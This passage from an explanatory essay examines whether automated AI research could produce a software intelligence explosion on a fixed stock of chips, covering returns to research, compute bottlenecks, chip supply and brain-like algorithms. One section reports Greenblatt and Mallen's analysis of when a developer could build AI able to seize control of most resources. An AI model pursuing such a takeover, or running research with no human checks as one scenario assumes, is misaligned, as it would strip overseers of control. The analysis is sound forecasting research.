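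The count of streams overstates the equivalent number of human workers. A stream running all day produces about 3 million tokens. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees each use about a million output tokens a day, and that the $300 a day some Apple engineers may spend would buy 25 million from Kimi K2.6. At that rate, one engineer would keep about eight streams running around the clock just for help with their own job.

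The first very capable system may also need far more compute to run than Kimi K2.6, which is probably much smaller than the best closed models of its time. It may also reach its best performance only by generating much more text per question, as o1 did when it raised its AIME score from 74% to 93% by producing 1,000 answers to each question and choosing among them. If a new capability needed a thousand streams for each copy, the chips from the example would run between 290 and 11,000 copies, or between 29 and 1,100 if the model also needed ten times as much compute per token.

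This partly restores the 2010 argument. The more a developer relies on long thinking to reach a new level of ability, the fewer copies it can run at that level, and the more its progress depends on adding chips. But the computing needed for a given level of ability has been falling quickly, so twenty-nine copies on launch day could soon become several hundred on the same chips.

### Chips that already have work

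If Anyone Builds It, the website of Yudkowsky and Soares, counts all the training hardware as available to run copies of the model once training ends. But developers also need that hardware to serve paying users, who want more inference than companies can easily supply. The shortage was visible in 2026. Epoch AI found that the world's inference capacity was growing about 3.4× a year, while demand for tokens seemed to be growing about 10×. At those rates, even a fivefold surplus of capacity would disappear in 18 months. Epoch AI also reported that Anthropic had reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours and that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% by May.

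The demand figures are shaky because they mix large models with small ones and input with output, but the reply is right about the price. A developer that uses a chip to run copies of its own AI loses what a customer would have paid for it, and that money helps buy the next chips. A country's whole stock of hardware would not be sitting idle on the day a powerful AI appears.

The copies could still run on research chips. When a training run ends, its chips stay on the research side of the company, which could give them to the copies without turning away any customers. The copies would compete for those chips with the next training run and with experiments. The research half of OpenAI's compute came to about 870,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A tenth of that would run about 150,000 long-context streams of a model like Kimi K2.6.

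Customers keep their share of the chips only as long as serving them is worth more to the company than using those chips for something else. If copies of a new model could substantially speed up the company's research, as the case for a software-driven explosion assumes, the company would have good reason to raise prices, tighten quotas and keep more chips for itself. This commercial decision could take effect within weeks.

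OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to an October 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Chip supply cannot support that pace for long. If such use took 1% of a developer's compute and kept doubling monthly, it would pass half within six months, and after that it could grow only about as fast as the developer added chips.

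## 2025: the case for a software-driven explosion on a fixed compute stock

A developer can move chips from one use to another only until none are left to move. Software improvements don't reach a limit that early, because each one lets every installed chip do more. If AI systems did the research behind those improvements, they might speed up their own progress without new hardware. A software intelligence explosion is progress that keeps accelerating this way on a fixed stock of compute.

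Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the case for a software-driven explosion on a fixed compute stock in a March 2025 Forethought report, which tried to measure what Yudkowsky had left open. They imagined AI that can do every task in AI research and asked whether each improvement it makes would bring the next one sooner.

### The condition for acceleration

They began with a toy example. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers hold enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. Ideas then get harder to find. If the next doubling takes six papers, two AIs need three months to write them, and if the one after takes 18, four AIs need four and a half. The workforce doubles each time but the work triples, so progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, two AIs write the next three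 papers in a month and a half, later doublings come faster still, and in this calculation efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

Economists describe the same race with an equation for the growth of a technology. Let A be software efficiency and R the research effort going on at a given moment:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R^λ

β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. λ sets how much parallel effort counts. At 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and below 1 they partly duplicate one another's work. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

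growth rate of A = R^λ ÷ A^β

When AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers the chips can run. R is then proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth therefore speeds up only if r = λ/β is above 1. If r equals 1, efficiency grows exponentially, and if r is below 1, growth slows.

Researchers can estimate r from history, before any AI does research. If effort and efficiency have both grown at steady rates, then R^λ ÷ A^β has stayed constant, which means that β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of R. So:

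r = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

Put another way, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research input doubles.

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, or equivalently 2^(λ(1/r−1)) times. If λ is 1, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last when r is 0.7, and 21% less time when r is 1.5. In the table, the first doubling takes one month.

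| Efficiency reached | r = 0.7: days for this doubling | r = 0.7: days so far | r = 1.5: days for this doubling | r = 1.5: days so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 4× | 41 | 71 | 24 | 55 |
| 8× | 55 | 126 | 19 | 74 |
| 16× | 74 | 201 | 15 | 89 |
| 32× | 100 | 300 | 12 | 101 |
| 64× | 134 | 435 | 10 | 111 |

With r at 1.5, efficiency would be up a thousandfold after about 133 days and a millionfold after 146, and the formula breaks down just after that. With r at 0.7, progress fades, but efficiency still rises about 30× within a year. Eth and Davidson compared that, very roughly, with the yearly gain of today's best systems from software and hardware together. The gain would come when AI could already do its own research, so even the case they call a "fizzle" would hardly be gentle.

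The pace also depends on λ. If λ is 0.3 and r is still 1.5, each doubling takes only 7% less time than the last, and the formula breaks down after 15 months instead of five. Duplicated effort, which is related to the serial bottleneck Sandberg described in 2010, can therefore stretch an explosion over a year or more without preventing it.

### What history suggests about r

The best data come from image recognition, where Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers. Its central estimate of r is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The same method gives 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a technique for finding the best use of limited resources), 1.6 for the data efficiency of game-playing AI, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divided a median improvement of 28% a year by the roughly 7% annual growth in American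 programming jobs and computer science degrees. The result is about 4, which they advised readers to treat with great caution.

They then argued for raising these estimates. Better training methods multiply with improvements made after pretraining, such as longer reasoning, and accounting for this might as much as double r. The estimates also measure only how much compute a fixed result needs, and including the new things that models learn to do might double r again. They put the current value of r between 1 and 4.

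In an explosion, however, the hardware would stop growing. Researchers have so far had ever larger machines, and each new scale has offered easy gains that no one had yet found. A fixed stock of chips would end that and would also limit experiments. The paper cuts the range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for both effects.

The middle of that range is near 1, so the historical record cannot settle whether an explosion would happen. The record also mostly covers other fields, and fields where researchers were easy to count and progress was easy to measure may not resemble language models. Still, an r of 1.5 would not be extreme, since Davidson had earlier estimated r at about 5 for graphics chips and about 7 for computing hardware as a whole.

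No fixed set of chips can do unlimited work, so r must eventually fall to zero. The earlier AI takes over research, the less software will have improved by then, and the more likely r is to be above 1.

### Training runs that take months

Even very fast researchers might have to wait for a new model to train. If each generation of AI can design only a slightly better successor, and each successor takes months to train, progress could never be faster than training time allows.

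Eth and Davidson replied that developers can improve a model without retraining it from scratch, through better prompts, better tools or short periods of extra training. DeepSeek, for example, turned V3 into a reasoning model in 198 hours. Eth and Davidson also argued that the length of a run is partly a choice. Developers now accept long runs because they lose little by waiting, but they would prefer shorter ones if a model were out of date within weeks.

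Efficiency gains can also shorten training runs. Suppose a run now takes two months and AI researchers make training 30 times as efficient. The developer could then train a model with ten times the effective compute in 20 days. If every later generation brought the same gain, successive runs would take about 60, 20, 7 and 2 days and so on, never totaling more than 90 days. Roughly a third of the progress, on a logarithmic scale, would go into speed instead of ability.

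The arithmetic assumes another thirtyfold gain in each generation, which r above 1 would have to produce, and the gains may not apply equally to small, fast runs. If the assumption holds, training time delays an explosion by a few months, which makes a takeoff over a weekend implausible but one within a year possible.

### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Thomas Houlden used the same equation for their simulations in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). In their scenario, a developer replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Compute stays constant, and nobody pauses to check what the AIs are doing.

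Davidson and Houlden first had to guess how much faster software would improve immediately after research labour rose 900-fold. Extra labour helps less and less, so by their formula, 30 times as many researchers would make progress 2.8 times as fast, and 30 times the thinking speed would make it 5.5 times as fast, or about 15 times together. This result depends heavily on the assumption that labour can replace experiments to a moderate degree. Answers from five researchers in an earlier survey imply a speed-up of about 10×, or 28× when they estimated each source of gain separately. Davidson and Houlden chose a range from 2× to 32×, with a median of 8×, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easier improvements.

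For r, they started from the image recognition figure and adjusted it step by step:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after pretraining | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new scale of hardware on which to find easy gains | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse between now and 2030 | 1.2 |

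The adjustments are mostly informed guesses, and small changes to them decide the result. The doubling in the second row is a compromise between small experiments with AI, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. The same steps end at 1.0 with the lower factor and 1.5 with the higher one. Davidson and Houlden allowed for this uncertainty with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

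They also set a ceiling on software progress, which the basic equation lacks. They thought training could become between a million and 10¹⁶ times as efficient after AI takes over research, starting from a first system that took 10²⁸ FLOP to train. They based this range on the same comparison with human learning that Davidson and his colleagues used in their paper on physical limits. One reason to expect so much room for improvement is that a brain has around 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about a billion moments of experience in 30 years, whereas language models train on many more pieces of data than they have parameters.

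In the simulations, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress accelerates only while r is above 1, which covers a share of the distance to the ceiling equal to 1 − 1/r, where r is the starting value. If r starts at 1.2, that share is a sixth. With a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away, the middle of the simulated range, progress accelerates for a little under two orders of magnitude and then slows. If r starts at 2.4, progress accelerates for more than six. The linear fall in r is assumed for convenience, and the ceiling is the least certain input. The largest gain in training efficiency that Epoch AI had found was about a hundredfold in three years, for models at the level of GPT-2.

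Davidson and Houlden measured the outcome in years of recent AI progress. They assumed that half of that progress had come from software, so making three years of progress through software alone requires six years' worth of software improvement. The table gives their results beside a simpler calculation, in which the initial speed-up continues with no acceleration and no ceiling.

| Progress at the recent pace | Time taken | Chance in the simulations | Chance if the initial speed-up just continues |
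|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The simpler calculation needs a steady speed-up of 6× for the first row and 20× for the third, and the last column gives the chance of drawing a speed-up that high from their range. Over a full year, the two calculations give almost the same results. The headline figures, about 60% and 20%, therefore depend mainly on the guess about the initial speed-up, and someone who doubts that r is above 1 could still accept them. Acceleration matters for the fastest outcomes, where it doubles the chance of three years' progress in four months.

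Three years of recent progress, the gap between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT, corresponds to about a thousandfold rise in effective compute. Davidson and Houlden thought 30 years of progress in one year would require a new kind of AI, which they did not model. Their view falls between expecting no explosion and expecting a very long one. The median scenario of *AI 2027* is faster than about 80% of their simulations.

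### Will powerful AI arrive before new factories?

Greenblatt and Mallen, who study the risks of AI, asked whether a developer could build AI able to take over the world before using AI to expand chip production to more than ten times the existing trend. They counted an AI as able to take over if it would have more than a 25% chance of gaining control of most resources, alone or with human allies, supposing that nobody else had powerful AI. If AI outperforms the best human experts before 2040, Greenblatt thought it about 75% likely that building such an AI before that expansion would be feasible and about 60% likely that it would happen.

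The order of events matters because factories take years to build and are hard to hide. A developer that hired out its AI to ASML, the maker of lithography machines, would reveal how powerful the AI was. The developer would also depend on ASML, which would give the company and the Dutch government some say in what happened next.

A software explosion is only one way to avoid that stage. A one-time research speedup from automation might be enough, or a developer might buy chips that factories now make for other purposes, or find a large algorithmic advance. Greenblatt's 75% is therefore higher than his estimate of roughly 50% for an explosion itself. He meant an explosion raising effective compute more than 500-fold above its trend, about five years of algorithmic progress.

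That estimate began with a calculation about language models. Greenblatt thought that algorithms had improved 3× to 4× a year, while research hardware grew 4× and the effective labour of researchers 1.6×. From some polling and his own guesses, he took it that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work 2.5 times as slowly, which implies that compute accounts for 40% of research progress and labour for 60%. A commenter then found a mistake in how he had combined these numbers. The corrected version, with algorithms improving 3.5× a year, is:

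r = 0.6 × ln 3.5 ÷ (0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6) = 0.9

With 4× instead of 3.5×, it comes to 0.99. Either way the explosion just fails.

Davidson replied in the same exchange that the calculation left out most of the value of smarter models. He argued that an algorithmic improvement that halves the compute needed for training gives roughly two doublings of useful research labour, because the models get smarter as well as more efficient. This would raise r from 0.9 to about 1.8. He also raised counterpoints, including the loss of easy gains at new hardware scales and the likelihood that compute would matter more as it became scarce. Greenblatt moved to about 60%. Because one assumption about the value of smarter models can double r, the estimate does not support much confidence in either direction, and Greenblatt's modest shift seems about right.

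Another commenter argued that AI could become far better than people at choosing experiments. The best human researchers may learn ten times as much from each experiment as very good ones, although their brains are nearly the same, so even the best people probably fall well short of what is possible. If that is right, AI could keep improving on a fixed number of chips by wasting fewer experiments. Greenblatt accepted that this could raise the returns, but neither he nor the commenter had data on how quickly such judgement improves with training.

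A commenter raised a more basic objection, seeing no reason for algorithms to start advancing without matching growth in hardware. Progress had come from increasing everything together, the commenter said, and hardware production had always grown more slowly than algorithms improved, so past trends already reflected that slower growth. Greenblatt answered that the slow growth of chip production had not yet held anyone back. Individual companies had increased their hardware spending three- to fourfold a year only because AI was taking a growing share of TSMC's output, roughly 20% at the time. If that continued, AI would need more than all of TSMC's output by 2027.

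The reply helps his case less than it first seems to. It shows that past growth came partly from a rising share, which cannot continue, so AI progress should soon fall below its old trend, as the commenter pointed out. A software explosion would have to overcome that slowdown first. Greenblatt accepted the slowdown and expected a long quiet period if powerful AI did not come soon.

### Cheaper AI researchers and more capable ones

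The figure r treats all improvements as interchangeable, as if enough weak researchers could always do the work of one brilliant one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026), an economist at the research organisation GovAI, tested what happens without that assumption. The paper separates two ways software can improve. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can do.

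In his model, an explosion requires AI both to need less compute per task and to do more kinds of tasks. If AI needs less compute but the list of tasks it can do grows too slowly, the tasks left to people hold up everything else. If AI can do more and more tasks without needing less compute for each, the fixed stock of chips is spread more thinly over them and no new researchers are added. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and the smaller of the two determines whether progress accelerates.

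Tadepalli divided the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. He estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of research staff at the leading developers grows about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithmic growth rates is 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a list of every research task. Tadepalli used data from METR, a non-profit that tests how long a task AI can complete. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributed 46% of the growth to software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimated that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. On these estimates, software progress alone would cut the human share of research by about two-thirds each year. He estimated r for capability at 3.45, well above the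 threshold. This estimate depends on σ, which here measures how easily one research task can replace another and which he set at 0.61.

He then repeated the calculation 200,000 times with different inputs. Both values exceeded 1 in 49% of cases, and efficiency was the weaker one in 80%. He warned that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence.

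Estimates of efficiency progress vary widely, and this variation accounts for 45% of his uncertainty about the outcome. His main source gives a logarithmic growth rate of 1.17 a year, which would put r at 1.36. Another source, which counts only gains that do not depend on using more compute, gives 0.09, which would put r at 0.10.

This result weakens Davidson's strongest argument for a high r, that smarter models make up for their higher cost. In Tadepalli's model, learning new tasks cannot make up for slow gains in efficiency. But improvement on tasks AI can already do counts as efficiency, and a measure based on the cost of reaching a fixed test score probably misses some of it. The model also leaves out experiments, and AI never takes over all research in it, so it has little bearing on the situation Eth and Davidson started from.

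### An algorithm that needs few chips

These estimates all extrapolate from improvements to existing methods. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2025 that the largest jump could instead come from a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the brain's. He expected this kind of algorithm to reach human-level general intelligence and language models to fall short of it. Because the brain learns so much with so little computation, such an algorithm might need very little compute, and today's chips would suddenly be more than enough.

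The size of the jump follows from others' estimates. Greenblatt and Mallen put the brain's computing speed at perhaps 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a tenth of an H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. One H100 could then run ten human-level minds, and the 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had sold by the end of 2025 could run 200 million. A human upbringing takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, so 10,000 H100s could do the equivalent training in 28 hours. The 10²⁸ FLOP that Davidson and Houlden assume would take the same chips more than 30 years. A medium-sized company could do the 28-hour run, and a government that watched only the largest training runs would not notice it.

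The argument does not depend on r being above 1 or on AI having done any research beforehand. A chip shortage hardly affects it either, because the chips already exist.

One reply is that a ten-thousandfold efficiency gain in one step would be far larger than any Epoch AI has found. The new algorithm would also have to match years of work on language models before anyone preferred it. A survey of many families of algorithms found almost no efficiency gains in nearly half of them over several decades, so a new kind of AI might stop improving.

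The brain may also be a poor guide to what chips can do. Evolution shaped the brain's circuits together with its way of learning, whereas a programmer must fit a new algorithm onto chips that other people designed for other calculations. Moving data to and from memory often limits those chips, and a count of operations ignores this. The estimates of 10¹⁴ and 10²⁴ could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

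Even a very good idea usually works poorly at first. Reasoning models, Greenblatt and Mallen's example of a large algorithmic advance, went through weak early versions inside OpenAI, and the company announced o3 about three months after o1's first release. DeepSeek copied the approach in about four months. If a brain-like algorithm followed that course, there would be months of warning and several competitors. Byrnes's case is strongest if, as a commenter on Bostrom's book had suggested, the right algorithm does nothing impressive until it is nearly complete.

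None of these replies rules out the scenario, and the simulations described above do not count against it, because they assume smooth trends and leave out new kinds of AI. Nobody has found a way to estimate how likely it is. If the estimate that the brain runs on about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is right, a general learner can run on that much compute, but that doesn't mean people will soon discover how to build one.

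### If only the chip supply grows

The earlier equation also applies when developers can no longer increase their share of chips and their chip stock, C, grows only as fast as factories can supply it. The number of AI researchers is then proportional to A × C instead of A alone. If r is below 1, software growth eventually settles at r/(1−r) times the growth rate of the chip stock, and effective compute, A × C, grows in proportion to C^(1/(1−r)).

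| Chip stock grows each year by | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× (the flat-production case for 2028) | 1.7× | 2.4× | 14× |
| 2.5× (the recent pace of additions) | 6× | 21× | about 10,000× |

These are yearly growth rates of effective compute after the initial burst, and they leave out experiments. At r = 0.5, slower chip production means slower AI progress, much as in the 2010 argument. At r = 0.9, progress is technically not an explosion, but effective compute grows faster than in recent years even when factories add few chips. How close r is to 1 therefore matters more than whether it is above or below 1.

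In the lower part of Eth and Davidson's range of 0.5 to 2 for r, chip supply sets the pace after a first burst, while in the upper part the chips already installed are enough for a software-driven explosion. Davidson and Houlden's simulations imply that the burst ends. As r falls towards zero near the ceiling on software, 1/(1−r) falls towards 1, and effective compute grows only as fast as the chip stock. Factories would then set the pace again, but only after software had made all its gains, possibly many factors of ten.

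Greenblatt expected a sharper split. If software progress is self-reinforcing, powerful AI arrives before factories expand much. If not, AI's economic value grows slowly for years, perhaps until about 2040, and then progress speeds up again. He thought factories would expand tenfold before powerful AI arrives only if AI was already producing well over $1 trillion of value a year, which he doubted would happen.

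In Tadepalli's equations, new chips add AI researchers just as better efficiency does. Building more chips could therefore make up for slow gains in efficiency and keep progress steady, but it could not make up for slow gains in capability, because more copies of an AI that cannot do a task still cannot do it.

In Byrnes's scenario, the growth of the chip stock mainly determines how large the jump is. If factories repeated their 2025 output every year, the stock would reach 60 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028, enough to run 600 million human-speed minds at ten per chip. If additions kept growing 2.5× a year, the stock would be enough to run about 3.5 billion.

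## 2025 and 2026: whether software research needs ever more compute

Most estimates of a software explosion focus on what happens when AI supplies more and more research labour. But AI research also requires experiments, which need chips. To find out whether an idea for a better training method works, a researcher usually has to train one model with the change and one without it, then compare the two. With a fixed stock of chips, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

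How serious this is depends on how easily research labour can replace research compute. Economists measure that with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, a developer that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. If σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, extra labour helps less and less, and a fixed amount of compute eventually caps the pace of research.

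### How a fixed stock of chips caps research speed

The usual formula for combining two inputs is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. Davidson applied it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

research speed = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

K is research compute and L is research labour, human and AI together. Both start at 1, so the speed starts at 1 too. Both weights are one half, so at the start a small increase in labour helps as much as an equal increase in compute.

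Now hold K at 1 and let L grow. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero and only the compute term remains:

highest speed = (½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(σ/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1 and the highest speed is 2¹, or 2×. With σ at about 0.83, ρ is −0.2 and the highest speed is 2⁵, or 32×. The table shows how research speeds up as it approaches these limits.

| Research labour grows by | Speed at σ = 0.5 | Speed at σ ≈ 0.83 | Speed at σ = 1 |
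|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.8× | 2.8× | 3.2× |
| 100× | 1.98× | 6× | 10× |
| 1,000× | 2× | 10× | 32× |
| 100,000× | 2× | 20× | 316× |
| Without limit | 2× | 32× | No limit |

Economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings between roughly 2× and 100×. The ceiling also depends on the weights. With Greenblatt's weights of 40% for compute and 60% for labour, the ceiling rises from 2× to 2.5× at σ = 0.5, and from 32× to 98× at σ ≈ 0.83.

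A ceiling on speed also limits how far software can get, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If unlimited labour multiplies research input by M, the speed-up has worn off once software is M^r times as efficient. At r = 1, the gain is 2× with σ at 0.5 and 32× with σ at 0.83. If efficiency was tripling every year when AI took over the research, and parallel researchers never duplicate one another's work, the 32× gain takes less than 11 months, compared with about three years at the old pace. Even a capped explosion could therefore be fairly sudden.

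Researchers at Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for σ in American manufacturing and argued that a software explosion with that σ would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson was unsure where the tenfold limit came from, but the same calculation explains the claim. At σ = 0.7 the ceiling is about 5×, so with r near 1 software would improve about fivefold before progress fell back to its old pace.

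Tadepalli's model has a similar ceiling, set by the tasks only people can do. With his σ of 0.61 between research tasks, unlimited AI labour multiplies research output at most about 6× when AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370× when it can do 90%. AI can raise this ceiling by learning to do more of the tasks, but that wouldn't raise a ceiling set by chips.

### What four laboratories bought as chips got cheaper

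Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, first worked out when an explosion is possible once AI can replace human researchers. If σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight has to exceed 1, so with equal weights r must be above 2. If σ is below 1, no value of r is enough unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case human researchers could set off an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu thought implausible. (Eth and Davidson had already lowered their range for r to allow for a fixed number of experiments, so their figures should not take the whole penalty again.)

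They then tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 observations in all, each covering one company in one year. If companies choose their inputs to keep costs down, then

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

and σ is the slope of a line through the data. The slope came out at 2.58. Compute had become far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had responded by using so much more of it per employee that its share of their spending rose. Labour and compute therefore looked like good substitutes.

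But the largest models had grown as well. If experiments are informative only when they are near the size of the best current models, cheaper chips may not make them cheaper. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation with research compute divided by the compute used in the company's training runs, which measures how many near-frontier experiments the company can run. Their new estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without more experiments.

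An invented example shows how the same behaviour can support both results. Suppose wages stay level, compute becomes ten times cheaper, and a company uses 30 times as much of it per researcher. Then σ is ln 30 ÷ ln 10, or about 1.5. Suppose also that the company's best models take 100 times as much compute to train. An experiment that uses a fixed fraction of that compute now costs ten times as much, and the company runs 0.3 times as many per researcher. Measured in these experiments, σ is ln 0.3 ÷ ln 0.1, or about 0.5.

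Whitfill and Wu pointed out that accounting for training compute would not have changed the estimate so much if raw compute were the right measure. This favours the lower estimate, but that estimate rests on worse data. They had no yearly record of research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, the ratio a news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warned that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for other research in 2024 as for final training runs, though the two sources may draw the line between training and research differently.

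Their headcounts also mix researchers with all other staff, and they filled many gaps in the wage data from job postings and salary websites. When they calculated the price of compute in a different way, the high estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They described the results as qualitatively similar in every test, but a σ below 1 would put a ceiling on research speed. Because the study covers so few companies and relies on so much guesswork, it mainly shows that the answer depends on what counts as an experiment.

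### Davidson's case against a low ceiling

Davidson gave several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research than in factories. Economists usually estimate σ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital differs about twofold, whereas an explosion would multiply research labour by thousands or millions. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms invent new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Factories take years to reorganise, but Davidson thought fast AI researchers might do it in days or weeks.

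The factory estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, while an explosion would bring smarter and faster ones. He cited a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. Their median answer was 6×. This matters for the ceiling because a better researcher learns more from the same experiment.

Davidson also thought the implied ceilings were too low. If σ is 0.5, a company that put trillions of superintelligent researchers to work tomorrow would only double its pace, even though they could choose better ideas, run smaller tests, stop failing experiments early and speed up the code at every level. He thought a ceiling below 10× implausible and was sceptical even of 30×. His view rests on intuition about a kind of research nobody has seen, and he accepted that a sceptic could simply believe the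 ceiling is low.

History gives him some support. The formula treats labour and compute alike, so at σ = 0.5 more compute could at most double the pace if labour stayed fixed. At 4.1× a year, training compute grows more than a millionfold in ten years, while the number of researchers has grown much less. If σ had been as low as 0.5 throughout, more compute should by now be almost worthless to developers, yet they spend tens of billions of dollars on it. The sceptic can again reply that compute should be measured by the number of near-frontier experiments, which has not grown a millionfold.

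Most of the dispute is therefore about how better software affects experiments. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and also train twice as many models of a given ability. Both inputs to research then rise together, the ceiling rises with them, and r above 1 could be enough for an explosion even with σ at 0.5. But if researchers need experiments near the size of the best models, better software doesn't increase the number they can run, because it makes the best models and the experiments more capable by the same factor.

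Davidson replied that the largest training runs had grown much faster than the world's compute for ten years, so the world had enough compute for fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet software progress had not slowed. This is good evidence about the world as a whole but weaker about a single developer, because a company whose budget grew as fast as its largest run could have kept running hundreds of experiments at a thousandth of that run's size.

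He concluded that σ was most likely between 0.83 and 1, and said that differences within this range would matter little until labour had grown about 100,000-fold. But under the formula, when labour has grown only 1,000-fold, research is already about three times as fast with σ at 1 as with σ at 0.83.

Davidson put the chance of a software explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%, meaning at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year without new hardware. With σ at 0.83, equal weights and a fixed number of experiments, r would have to be above 3 for software to improve that much before falling back to its old pace. His estimate therefore relies on σ being closer to 1 or on experiments needing less compute as software improves.

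### Algorithms that pay off only in large runs

Chips could also limit software progress if better algorithms deliver their gains only in ever larger training runs. Epoch AI had estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where that improvement came from.

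They trained small versions of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and changed one component at a time to see how much compute each version needed to reach the same error rate. Most of the changes made over the years reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate reductions gave an expected efficiency gain of 21.7× for a modern small model over an LSTM, the design that came before the Transformer. The measured gain was 7.9×, because some improvements overlap.

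They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. When the models had to reach an easy error target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute, and for a harder target it needed 29 times as much. Extended to the compute budgets of 2023, the trend gives an advantage of 352×. Another 3.7× came from a better rule for dividing a compute budget between the size of the model and the amount of training data, which also matters more in large runs. Everything else they counted added 2.6×:

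352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from the two changes that help more in larger runs. In runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms had improved about 20×, less than the 32× that ten years of Moore's law would bring.

Some of what looks like software progress would therefore have stopped if training runs had stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) published in September, illustrates this with an extreme case:

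capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising A alone to 1,000 changes nothing, because the run is too small to use the better algorithms. Then doubling T to 20 raises capability to 400. If capability worked this way, AI researchers could make huge discoveries on a fixed stock of chips and see no benefit until the next chips arrived.

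The evidence does not show that the real world is this extreme. Gundlach and colleagues' largest models had 29 million parameters, so the 352× figure is extrapolated over several orders of magnitude, and small errors in the slope would change it a lot. They ran few experiments to find the best settings for LSTMs at larger sizes, and they left out better training data and reinforcement learning, two important sources of recent gains.

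Developers may also have found algorithms suited to large runs because their runs kept growing. Cunningham and colleagues pointed out that a developer with a fixed amount of compute would have a reason to look for algorithms that use it better. Runs would also still be enormous after they stopped growing, so a developer who found a successor to the Transformer could immediately use it in a run of 10²⁷ FLOP and get whatever advantage it has at that size.

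The study also gives a reason to expect uneven progress. The change from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, more than all the smaller improvements combined. A chip shortage would limit the gains from scaling up such a design, but it would not prevent the next one from arriving suddenly.

The findings also support Eth and Davidson's decision to lower r for a fixed stock of chips, since some past gains credited to research may have come from growing compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives this as a reason to distrust the historical figures, along with the difficulty of deciding which researchers to count.

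### How much compute new ideas have needed

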